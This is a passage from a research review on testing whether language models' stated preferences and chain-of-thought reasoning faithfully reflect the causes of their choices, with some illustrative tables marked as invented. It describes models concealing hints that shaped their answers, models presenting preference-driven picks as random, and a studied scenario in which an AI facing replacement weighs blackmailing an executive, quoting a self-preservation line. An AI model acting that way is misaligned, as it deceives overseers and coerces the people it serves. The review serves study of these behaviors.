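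A further test used 314 cases where the attribute the model named differed from the one inferred from its choices, and removed one of the two from the problem to see which account was more accurate. Removing the inferred attribute changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, compared with 36.0% for the named one. This is better evidence than the match rate because it tests what the choice depends on instead of comparing two descriptions of it. The results also show that the named attribute often had some influence.

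### Choices that predict only other choices

Weights that predict held-out choices may still predict little other behavior. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving people of different nationalities or adopting different policies. They fitted a utility to each outcome, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices.

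The researchers then used the outcomes as prizes. The models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition, and were told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. In one version of the prompt, the prize was an outcome the model had ranked high, and in the other, one it had ranked low. Three other models judged each pair of entries without knowing which prize each was written for.

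| First version | Second version | Judges preferred the first |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for extra effort | No plea | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The high-ranked outcome made no detectable difference to the judged quality of the essays, either overall (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%) or in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. A plea for effort made a difference in 25 of the 28, so the models could write better and the judges could detect the improvement. Larger differences in utility did not help, and letting the models reason before writing gave a similar result.

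Zhou and Ackerman conclude that consistent choices are not evidence that an outcome motivates a model. This is well supported for writing quality, although models in their experiment wrote worse when success would fund something harmful, so they did not ignore the consequences altogether. Training models not to help with harm might explain this even if the fitted utilities played no role. The prizes may also have seemed unreal. A reader commenting on *do llms have desires*, a forum post about the experiment, noted that it is hard to keep an essay task realistic when human lives are at stake.

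The 94.4% for "held-out choices" refers to new pairs in the same format as the old ones. A similarly high score for gambles would not show that the same utilities predict the model's prices, let alone how it manages a budget.

### From preferences to advice and performance

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same stated preferences predicted several kinds of behavior. Five unnamed leading models compared 72 possible recipients of donations. Their preferences were stable, in that rankings built from pairwise comparisons agreed closely with rankings the models gave directly (correlations of 0.91 to 0.92).

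In separate calls, the researchers asked for help on behalf of a user:

| Behavior | Relationship to stated preferences |
|---|---|
| Choosing which of two recipients the user should donate to | Correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Dividing $100,000 among recipients | Correlations of 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing to advise on a donation | More refusals for less-preferred recipients (0.57 to 0.83) |
| Answering reading questions to win money for a recipient | Two models slightly better for preferred recipients, one slightly worse, two no clear difference |
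| Completing multistep tasks to win money for a recipient | No detectable difference |

The near-perfect result for advice is less surprising than it looks, because "which do you prefer?" and "which should I donate to?" are very similar questions. The donation prompt also called the decision subjective, which may have encouraged models to use their own preferences. The refusal result is more interesting, because nobody had asked the models to express a preference by refusing.

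Accuracy on reading questions differed by less than one percentage point between the most and least preferred recipients. The multistep tests used only ten recipients and five runs of each task, so they could have missed a difference that small. Slama and colleagues also kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, and their correlations don't show that preferences caused the behavior.

Preferences can also affect tasks where they should play no part. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick at random between two leisure activities for a user who wanted a tiebreaker. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models picked activities more often if they had rated them highly in a separate conversation, but mostly presented the picks as random. In an exploratory experiment, models also put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favored the recipient. This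 conflicts with the simplest reading of Zhou and Ackerman's result, which is that preferences never affect effort. The results may differ because a money transfer benefits the recipient directly, while an essay benefits the recipient only if it wins an imaginary prize.

### When a stated priority is a usable forecast

Stated priorities predict choices best when the question closely resembles the decision. Donation preferences predicted donation advice almost perfectly but barely predicted performance on reading questions. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* that questions about a specific behavior were more informative than broad personality traits. They also found that self-reports and behavior often stopped agreeing when the two were in separate contexts, so a forecast tested within one conversation may fail in the next. Even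 preferences inferred from a model's answers can transfer badly. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), such preferences mispredicted outcomes in the final rounds of games.

Firm preferences predict choices better than weak ones. If a model answers "it depends" when allowed to, its forced answer to the same question is probably a poor predictor. The direction of a stated priority also seems more reliable than its size. A model that rates missed illnesses as worse than false alarms may well act that way, but its stated ratio of 9 to 1 is a poor basis for predicting what it will do with a patient who has a 15% chance of illness.

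A forecast based on a model's stated priorities is worth testing directly if the tester can collect a few hundred decisions. Suppose a model says that it treats a missed illness as nine times as bad as a false alarm. The tester could collect 400 decisions, including many about patients with a 5% to 30% chance of illness, and estimate the model's costs from half of them. They could then predict the other half using the stated costs, the estimated costs, and a baseline that always picks the model's most common action. If these predictions were right 78%, 82% and 60% of the time, the stated costs would be a usable forecast for similar patients and prompts. If the stated costs were right only 55% of the time, below the 60% baseline, the tester would do better to ignore them.

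The same test works for a model whose stated rule is to choose by expected value, if gambles replace patients and the size of the risk premium replaces the cost ratio. The test measures only how well a stated rule predicts choices, not whether the fitted numbers describe the model's actual preferences. Checking the method against a correct answer would require models trained to have known preferences.

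## Editing the reasoning to see whether the choice changes

A stated reason can predict a choice well without having caused it. Psychologists encountered this problem long before language models existed, when they asked people to explain choices whose causes the experimenters could measure or control.

### Reasons for choices people did not make

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a consumer survey in which 52 passersby judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People picked the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice when the interviewer asked directly. In another experiment, students read a passage from a novel in which a baby drowns, some with and some without a description of the baby's messy crib.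 The description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact, yet 86% of those who read it said it had increased the impact.

Nisbett and Wilson concede that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects more broadly that introspection is properly about the process of deciding, not its causes, so failing to name a cause does not make introspection untrustworthy. This may defend introspection, but it does little to help anyone predict from stated reasons what would change a choice.

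Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, went further and changed the choice itself. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People objected at the time to 46 of 354 swaps (13%). They explained the swapped choices in as much detail and with as much confidence as their other choices. Some cited a feature that only the substituted face had, which cannot have been a reason for the original choice.

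People may show this effect, called choice blindness, partly because they are reluctant to speak up. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on a computer with 41 people and color photographs. People objected to 56% of the swaps at the time, and afterward they picked out 83% of the swaps they had let pass. Their pupils had also widened at the swaps they did not mention. But eight of the ten people who never objected said they had given reasons for the picture they had rejected. These results weaken the claim that people fail to notice the swaps, but not the finding that they can fluently justify a choice they did not make.

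### Five ways to interfere with a model's reasoning

A tester can stop a language model's reasoning partway, rewrite a line, and restart from the same point. The table gives the simplest interpretation of each result.

| Test | Procedure | If the answer changes | If it stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Cut the reasoning after a sentence and require an answer | The later text mattered | The model could already give this answer at the cut |
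| Error insertion | Change a figure or claim, then let the model go on | The altered text affected the answer | The text was decorative, or the model repaired it |
| Paraphrase | Reword the reasoning but keep its meaning | The wording mattered, or the new version lost something | The exact wording did not matter |
| Resampling | Delete everything from one sentence onward and have the model write it again, many times | The deleted sentence made a difference | The sentence mattered little, or the model wrote the same idea again |
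| Unlearning | Retrain the model to lose the content of one step, then ask for an answer without reasoning | The model relied on that content | The retraining missed it, the model had another route, or it never used the step |

Lanham, Chen and colleagues proposed the truncation test in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). The models they tested are long obsolete, but their warning still applies: whether reasoning comes before or after a decision does not determine whether it is faithful. For example, a model might settle on the P-bet immediately because a win is likelier, then truthfully write that as its reason. Cutting that explanation would not change the choice, even though it is accurate.

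### Cutting the reasoning short

Truncation experiments suggest that models often have an answer well before they stop reasoning. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) stopped Qwen3 models after every sentence of reasoning and required an answer. Qwen3-4B changed its answer on only 32% of questions, and it wrote about 760 more tokens on average after the last change.

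That percentage depends on how many of the questions need written reasoning. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) dropped every question that a model answered correctly without reasoning. On the remaining problems in mathematics, logic and science, a single sentence of reasoning usually took the model from no firm answer to its final answer. Gemma 4 26B typically reached this point after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%.

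Most simple gambles are probably the kind of question that Scalena and colleagues dropped. A current model can multiply 0.2 by $20 without writing anything down, so its choice may be the same at the first sentence as at the last. Truncation then couldn't distinguish a model that rationalizes from one that calculated silently and wrote out the steps afterward. Chance agreement is also more common with only two options, because a model that answered at random after a cut would match its final choice half the time. Testers should therefore repeat each cut many times. They should also compare it with a cut elsewhere in the same answer, as *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) does.

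Deliberately cutting the reasoning short is useful, but a token limit can also cut it short by accident and make the results misleading. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) tested a question about getting to a car wash, where walking is a mistake because the car has to get there too. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, a reasoning model seemed to make the mistake in 45% to 95% of answers, depending on the prompt. But the limit had stopped 31 answers mid-reasoning, before the model gave a choice. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the rate was 85% to 100%, and the apparent benefit of reasoning disappeared.

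### Changing a step

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) makes the most drastic edits, either replacing all the reasoning with an ellipsis or inserting a mistake that implies the opposite answer. Scalena and colleagues made subtler edits, shifting numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition mathematics problems by up to 5 in either direction. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the model had settled on its answer, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they changed the same share after that point.

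They conclude that the later reasoning has little or no influence, which is a little too strong. In the second condition the model could still read the correct working, whereas in the first it had only the damaged working. And when they changed half of the later numbers, the answer stayed the same in only 72% of runs, so the model can still respond to errors in its later reasoning, even if it may not need that reasoning.

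A changed answer is more informative when the tester has predicted what it should change to. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave Qwen3 models chains of invented facts to look up, then replaced one intermediate result with another whose consequences they knew. Qwen3-4B gave the predicted answer 88.2% of the time. When they altered only the model's internal representation of that step, and not the text, it did so 76.9% of the time. They infer that text edits overstate how far a model relies on its reasoning, perhaps because it rereads the altered text and follows it. The gap was widest on the easiest problems, at about 20 percentage points, so text edits may be especially misleading in tests that use simple gambles.

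A model's choice can also change because the model copies a conclusion stated in the edited reasoning. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) checks for this in models that choose movements, where inserted reasoning might contain words such as "turn right". With gambles, the simplest precaution is to change a number in the reasoning and cut off the rest before the preferred gamble is named.

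An unchanged answer may mean that the model corrected the error, and models vary widely in how well they do this. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models often reach the right answer despite an inserted mistake. But the four smaller open models in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) recovered less than 40% of the time, even when they were given the error's location. Running two versions of the test can help distinguish correcting the error from ignoring it. One version lets the model continue after the mistake, and the other requires an immediate answer. If the mistake changes the answer only in the second version, the model probably corrected it in the first.

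### When the model resists the edit

The closest experiment to editing a model's reasoning about a choice between gambles used questions about ordinary tastes. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as whether they would pick indie games or blockbusters. They kept the questions that a model answered the same way in all seven wordings, then began the model's reasoning with an unfinished argument for the option it normally rejects.

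Claude Opus 4.5 moved away from the inserted argument in 48.6% of cases, usually back to its normal choice. In about half of those cases, it did not identify the text as foreign when asked afterward. In another 11% of all cases, it recognized the text as foreign but followed it anyway. A tester who removes only the answers in which the model complains about tampering will therefore miss much of the resistance. One limitation is that users cannot edit Claude's hidden reasoning, so the researchers put an imitation of it in the visible answer.

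Other models seem much worse at noticing edits. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested four open reasoning models on science and mathematics questions. Even when warned that someone might have altered their reasoning, the models were generally only slightly better than chance at telling whether anyone had, and without the warning they were no better than chance. Many of these edits, such as paraphrases, gave the models no reason to change their answer, while Wang and colleagues' edits opposed a settled preference. That may explain some of the difference between the two results.

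Paraphrasing a step is useful mainly as a control. On one set of questions, Napa and colleagues told models that someone had reworded a step, and the models located it less than 10% of the time. If a reworded calculation changes a model's choices about as often as a falsified one, the false number is probably not the cause. Editing a single step may also not be enough to change the choice. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026), deleting a step, replacing it with filler and paraphrasing it had very similar results, apparently because the model could recover what it needed from other steps.

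### Letting the model write the replacement

Resampling avoids inserting outside text into the reasoning by having the model write the alternative itself. *Thought Anchors* (2025) used it to estimate the importance of individual sentences, and Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) extended the method in *Thought Branches*. They studied four open models in a scenario where an AI assistant, about to be replaced, discovers an executive's affair and may resort to blackmail. For each sentence of the reasoning, they generated 100 continuations from that point and measured how the outcomes changed.

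A deleted idea often comes back a few sentences later, so Macar and colleagues kept regenerating the reasoning until it no longer did. They call the number of attempts needed the idea's resilience. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them barely changed how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences that formed a plan had a larger effect. Without this test, a reader could easily have taken self-preservation for the motive.

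In the same experiment, Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern that were handwritten or taken from other contexts or models. These had little effect on the rate of blackmail. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail. An unchanged choice after a handwritten edit is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning doesn't affect the choice, because the inserted sentence may not be one the model would have written there.

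This seems to conflict with the 88.2% from Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, but the tasks are very different. Each step in looking up a fact requires the result of the one before, while a decision about blackmail can draw on many considerations at once. A choice between gambles has some of both, because the expected values are intermediate results but the attitude to risk is not.

Resampling also helps prevent overestimating the effect of the last sentence. In a hiring task that Macar and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B, the model rejected the candidate 99% of the time after writing "Therefore, the answer is no". But the sentence itself had a tiny effect, because the earlier reasoning had already determined the decision. In reasoning about gambles, "so the P-bet is better" would probably have a similarly small effect.

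### Removing the knowledge behind a step

Unlearning changes the model instead of its written reasoning, which avoids the problems of the model rereading edited text or rewriting deleted text. In *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025), researchers retrain a model until it is unlikely to produce a particular step, while trying to keep the rest of its behavior intact. They then ask the original question without allowing any reasoning. If the answer changes, they count the step as faithful. They also measure how much probability moved away from the original answer.

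The share of answers that change is a lower bound on faithfulness, because an unchanged answer has the three possible explanations in the table. A changed answer is good evidence only if the retraining did no wider damage. Unlearning "0.2 × $20 = $4" could harm a model's multiplication in general, so a tester would need to check its arithmetic on other problems. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) notes that the test applies only when the model gives the same answer with and without reasoning. This excludes choices that reasoning reverses, which are often the most interesting.

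### Telling the model it chose the other option

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, ran a choice-blindness experiment on people and models. Fifty people compared pairs of AI responses and then explained their choices, but on some trials the screen presented the rejected response as their choice. They failed to object to 91% of the swaps. Fifteen models made similar comparisons, and Wu then calmly told them that they had preferred the other response. Nine models accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4.1% to 33.0% of the time.

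In another version, the models' first answer gave a choice without reasons. DeepSeek-R1 then accepted the false claim 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. Acceptance rose significantly in only four of the 15 models, though the abstract presents a rise to over 50% as a general result. Six models almost always detected the error either way.

These results reveal little about whether a model remembers choosing. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), researchers told models to choose secretly from ten numbered options. No particular choice existed until one appeared in the text, and the models' later answers were spread across the options. Once the text contained a choice, the models followed it about 99% of the time. A person who picks a face remembers it, and the experimenter can't erase that memory. A model in Wu's experiment could look up its earlier answer, but if a tester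 edits that answer too, the model has no record of its original choice and can object only because of its present preference.

The wording of the swap matters too. When Wu correctly stated the model's choice but urged it to reconsider, the median model gave in 91.4% of the time, which measures compliance with pressure. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) describes models that keep reasoning correctly under repeated pressure but switch to a wrong answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), a model tended to stick to an earlier answer shown as its own, but did so much less when the prompt attributed the answer to another model.

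After a model picks the P-bet, a tester could tell it that it had picked the $-bet and ask why. A fluent defense of the $-bet would show that the model can rationalize, but not that its original reasons for the P-bet were rationalizations.

### A proposed test on the $5/$20 pair

None of the work cited here ran any of these tests on choices between gambles, so the following design is a proposal. It requires an open-weight model whose reasoning the tester can edit.

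1. Collect 200 answers in which the model calculates an expected value of $4 for both bets and then picks the P-bet.
2. Cut each answer just after the second calculation, before the model compares the bets or announces a choice.
3. Make four versions of each: the original text, one with the P-bet's value changed to $3, one with the $-bet's value changed to $3, and one with both changed to $3.
4. Let the model continue from each version and count how often it switches to the $-bet.
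5. Record how often the model restores the correct $4.

The control edit changes both values. It contains the same kind of false arithmetic but keeps the bets' expected values equal, so a model that compares them has no new reason to switch. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) uses similar small changes to numbers to find which reasoning steps affect the answer. The results in this table are invented.

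| Version | Switches to the $-bet |
|---|---|
| Original text | 20% |
| Both values changed to $3 | 22% |
| P-bet's value changed to $3 | 55% |
| $-bet's value changed to $3 | 5% |

The model switches 20% of the time even with the original text, because it samples a new continuation. The effect of the edit is therefore the difference from the control, 55% − 22% = 33 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 9 points. This would be good evidence that the written value influences the choice, but it would not mean that the model maximizes expected value, since it still chooses the P-bet 45% of the time when the $-bet has the higher expected value by its own figures.

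The edit's effect looks smaller when the model repairs the altered text. Suppose the model restores the $4 in 30% of the continuations with the altered P-bet value, and switches in 20% of those, as it does with the original text. If it switches in 55% of all the continuations, it must switch in 70% of the rest, since 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 70% = 55%. The tester should report both the 55% and the 70%, because the repaired continuations may differ from the others in ways that also affect the choice.

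If the edit didn't change the choice, the choice might not depend on the written calculation. The model might also have recalculated the value without writing it out, which would be less likely for gambles with harder arithmetic. Or it might have been choosing the gamble more likely to win, so the tester should group the answers by their stated decision rule before comparing the versions.

Resampling works better for testing a reason such as "I would rather have the likelier win". The tester can regenerate the answer from that sentence onward, discarding any continuation that repeats the idea, until 100 remain without it. If the model still picks the P-bet as often as before, the stated preference for a likely win probably did not decide the choice.

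## Changing the inputs, reading activations and training in known preferences

A tester who can't edit a model's hidden reasoning can still change the question. If the change alters the model's choice but the model's stated reasons don't mention it, those reasons omit something that affected the choice. A tester with access to the model's internals can also check whether they predict its answer before it writes any reasoning. A tester who can train the model can give it preferences with known weights and compare its reports with those weights.

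### Hints that go unmentioned

Miles Turpin and colleagues ran influential early tests of this kind in 2023. In one, a model judged two people from different social groups in a deliberately ambiguous situation. The prompt included weak evidence, such as what each person was doing, that made either answer slightly more plausible. Models sometimes gave a socially biased answer and justified it with the weak evidence. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) describes and reuses this test.

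Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models by putting hints about the answer in the prompt. According to *Committed Before Reasoning*, when the models had demonstrably used a hint, they mentioned it only 25% to 39% of the time.

Such percentages are easy to get wrong when there are only two options. Suppose a tester adds "A finance professor prefers the $-bet" to the $5/$20 question. The model picks the $-bet in 20 calls out of 100 without the hint and 50 out of 100 with it, and 35 of those 50 answers never mention the professor. The hint probably changed only about 30 answers, because the model would have picked the $-bet in about 20 of those 50 calls anyway. If all 15 answers that mention the professor are among those 30, half of the changed answers omit the hint, and if none are, all of them do. The rate at which the model concealed the hint's influence could therefore be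 anywhere from 50% to 100%, so reporting it as 70% (35 of 50) could be too high or too low.

Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, use a more cautious measure. They subtract the no-hint baseline from the share of answers that follow the hint without mentioning it, which here gives 35% − 20% = 15 percentage points. They tested eleven models on science questions that each model could answer correctly at least half the time, and planted a wrong answer in the text around the question. The difference ranged from 3 points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 points for GPT-5.5.

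They also measure separately how often a model follows a hint and how often it fails to mention a hint it followed. Gemini 3 Flash followed hints most often but ranked in the middle of the group for failing to mention them. GPT-5.5 had the highest rate of omission, though it followed hints only moderately often. Some of its omissions may occur because OpenAI's interface does not return the full chain of thought.

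*CRoS* (2026) reduces chance matches by using wrong hints, questions the model answers correctly without hints, and open-ended answers. Choices between gambles often have no correct answer, so a tester has to rely on more calls to the model instead. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) uses 200 to 500 answers per question for each version of the prompt.

Reasoning that omits a hint is not necessarily a rationalization. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that written reasoning is a compressed account, which can be incomplete without being false. In its tests of three small models, at least 80% of the answers changed by a hint did not mention the hint. With repeated sampling, however, the chance that at least one of 16 answers to a question mentioned a professor's hint was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B. The chance stayed below 50% for the other two models, and drawing more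 answers made little difference when the hint was in metadata.

The 90% offers limited reassurance, because a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its answers will mention it at least once in 16 attempts 89% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89). Someone who reads a single answer from such a model will usually see no mention of the hint.

A more useful test may be whether a reader could predict from the reasoning how the model would have answered without the hint. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) trains models to pass this test. In one example, the trained model gave its reasons for answering yes, wrote that it would defer to the user's opinion, and then answered no.

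### Contradictory answers, each with a justification

Hints are artificial, and a model might reasonably treat one as information. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) avoided them in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* by asking factual questions in both directions. When asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no in 198 of 200 cases. In the example they print, its reasoning correctly placed India in the Northern Hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it again answered no in 126 of 200 cases. This time its reasoning was that "south" means little for places on different continents.

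They gave 4,834 such pairs to 15 models, with ten answers per question, and flagged a pair only if it met three conditions:

- The share of correct answers differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two questions.
- The model leaned toward yes or toward no across the whole group of similar questions.
- That lean favored the wrong answer on the question with lower accuracy.

The rate of flagged pairs was 13.5% for GPT-4o mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small reasoning budget. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that around 2% of the dataset is still ambiguous, which could easily account for Claude's two flagged pairs, so the lowest rates are imprecise. Earlier versions with weaker filters gave rates of 3.2% to 19.6%.

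In about half of the flagged pairs, the model cited different facts in the two directions, such as two release dates for the same film. It may have changed the facts to fit an answer, or the new wording may have changed what it recalled. In about another 18%, it used the same facts but argued differently, which a difference in recall can't explain.

Gambles suit this test because the prompt supplies every fact. But the $5/$20 pair is a poor choice, because a risk-neutral model can truthfully answer no when asked whether each bet is better than the other. A tester should use gambles of clearly unequal value, or count only a yes to both questions as a contradiction.

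### Factors cited and factors that matter

Matton and colleagues compare the factors that a model's explanations cite with those that affect its answers. A second model lists the factors in a question and edits them one at a time, and the tested model answers each version 50 times. If it picks an option with probability p before an edit and p′ afterward, the effect of the edit with two options is

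effect = p′ ln(p′/p) + (1 − p′) ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p))

This effect is zero if the choices stay the same and grows as they change. The faithfulness score is the correlation, across factors, between each factor's effect and how often the explanations cite it. The table applies the method to the $5/$20 pair with invented results. In this example, the model picks the P-bet 80% of the time before any edit.

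| Edit | Picks the P-bet | Effect | Explanations citing the factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-bet's chance of winning cut to 70% | 50% | 0.22 | 100% |
| $-bet's prize cut to $15 | 84% | 0.01 | 90% |
| Order of the bets swapped | 55% | 0.16 | 0% |

The correlation is about −0.14, but with three factors it is too unstable to mean much. The individual rows are more useful because they show that the explanations overstate the importance of the prize and never mention the order, which has a large effect.

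One of Matton and colleagues' examples has the same kind of omission. GPT-3.5 judged a 26-year-old woman better qualified for a nursing job than a 54-year-old man 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it favored the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. None of its explanations mentioned gender. (Zheng's irrelevant pictures also changed choices, but the one-word replies left no explanations to check.)

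Across 30 questions about social situations, the scores were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On medical questions, they were lower, at 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34. The scores are too uncertain to rank the models with confidence, since GPT-4o's 0.56 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.86. A model with a higher score can also have a worse fault. GPT-3.5's explanations more often concealed a social bias, while GPT-4o's more often concealed that it had declined to choose because of the mention of social identity.

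Matton and colleagues acknowledge that correlated factors can make this method's results misleading, and gambles have many such factors. Cutting the P-bet's chance of winning also cuts its expected value from $4.00 to $3.50. A model that cites expected value may therefore be describing its choice accurately, even though the table attributes the effect to the probability. Raising the prize to $5.71 at the same time would keep the expected value at about $4 and isolate the effect of the probability.

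### Predicting the answer before the reasoning

At each layer, a language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token it processes. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict something from these activations. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox and colleagues recorded activations at the last token before the reasoning began. They averaged the activations separately for questions the model later answered yes and questions it later answered no, then used the difference between the two averages to predict its answers to new questions.

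The table shows the AUC of the predictions, averaged over five small models. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

| Task | Accuracy gained from written reasoning | AUC before the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 1.2 points | 0.996 |
| Judging social behavior | −0.2 points | 0.996 |
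| Judging claims about sports | 9.4 points | 0.910 |
| Logical deduction | 9.7 points | 0.748 |

The first two rows fit the idea that the answers were fixed before the models began to write. But reasoning helped about as much on sports as on logic, and the answers about sports were much easier to predict. Gemma 2 9B is an even clearer exception, because reasoning raised its accuracy on logic from 65.4% to 89.6%, yet its AUC of 0.878 was the highest of the five models on that task. An answer can therefore be fairly predictable even when the model needs written reasoning to get it right.

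A probe that predicts a model's choice may be detecting features of the question instead of a decision. For example, if a program calculated the expected values of two gambles and picked the higher, a probe could predict many of its choices from the size of the prizes before the program had multiplied anything. A tester should therefore fit a second classifier to the payoffs and probabilities alone, and check whether the activations predict choices better than that classifier does.

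A probe may do little better than a simple baseline. In *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a probe for whether a model's physics answers were sensitive to a shortcut had an AUC of 0.760, while a predictor based only on the model's uncertainty had an AUC of 0.727. The difference could easily be due to chance.

A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use, as *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out. To test whether a model uses what the probe finds, Cox and colleagues added the probe's direction to the activations. This changed answers more often than adding a random direction of the same size. One model supported its new answer by writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. But they added the direction at every token of the reasoning, so the answers may have changed because the reasoning did. In a reasoning model,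 neither direction changed many answers.

Apart from tiny numerical differences, a model's activations before the first sampled token are the same every time a tester sends the same prompt. If the model picks the P-bet in 60 runs out of 100, those activations can't predict which 60. The tester can therefore conclude, without a probe, that each choice depends on the text sampled in that run or on the final draw.

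*Why2Speak* (2026) warns that a probe applied after the reasoning may instead recover the explanation from the text the model has just written. Agreement between the probe and the explanation is therefore no evidence of what the model had decided beforehand.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a probe to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b throughout their reasoning. They compared its predictions with those of another model that read only the text so far. On general-knowledge questions, the probe was accurate early and the other model caught up later. On graduate-level science questions, the two improved at almost the same rate for DeepSeek-R1, but their rates matched less closely for gpt-oss-120b.

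Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the probe predicts the answer earlier than the reader does, which is a stronger word than the evidence supports. The reader could decline to answer until the text indicated a conclusion, so a model honestly checking a tentative answer would produce the same gap. Backtracking and sudden realizations also appeared almost exclusively in responses where the probe's prediction shifted a lot, which suggests they reflected real uncertainty. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) gives another reason to distinguish early commitment from unfaithfulness. Answers stayed the same with and without reasoning mostly when the model's initial belief was strong, but unfaithful reasoning was more common when that belief was weak.

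Probes are more informative when the tester knows what changed the answer. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three small models questions with and without hints. Probes applied before any reasoning predicted which answers a hint would change about as well as GPT-5 nano detected them from the complete reasoning. Probes applied after the reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano, although a stronger model reading the same text might have matched them.

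*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) used a similar design with news articles. In 107 cases, removing an article changed the model's forecast but not its stated reasoning. In 78.5% of those cases, the probe's output moved in the same direction as the forecast.

### Preferences that the tester put there

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. Each character had random weights from −100 to 100 on five attributes and preferred the option with the higher weighted total. The training data included 50 choices per character but not the weights. The researchers then inferred the weights from the models' new choices and, in separate calls, asked the models to state them.

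The table gives the correlation between stated and inferred weights.

| Condition | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on correct reports about other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row rules out common sense as the main explanation, because the original models could not guess the weights. Training on reports also raised the correlation for new characters whose preferences had not been trained in, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. Still, a correlation of 0.54 accounts for only about 29% of the variation in the weights, so any one stated weight could be far off.

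Jan Betley and colleagues had earlier run a simpler version with gambles. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained to make risk-seeking choices called themselves risk-seeking when asked about lotteries.

Accurate reports do not prove that a model inspects its own decisions. Plunkett and colleagues note that training on the choices may also have taught the models to give matching descriptions. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) count a report as introspection only if it depends on internal states that nobody could infer from the prompt and the model represents those states as its own. Using random preference weights largely meets the first condition but does not show whether the second is met. Whether the model introspects matters little if the goal is only to predict its choices from the weights it states.

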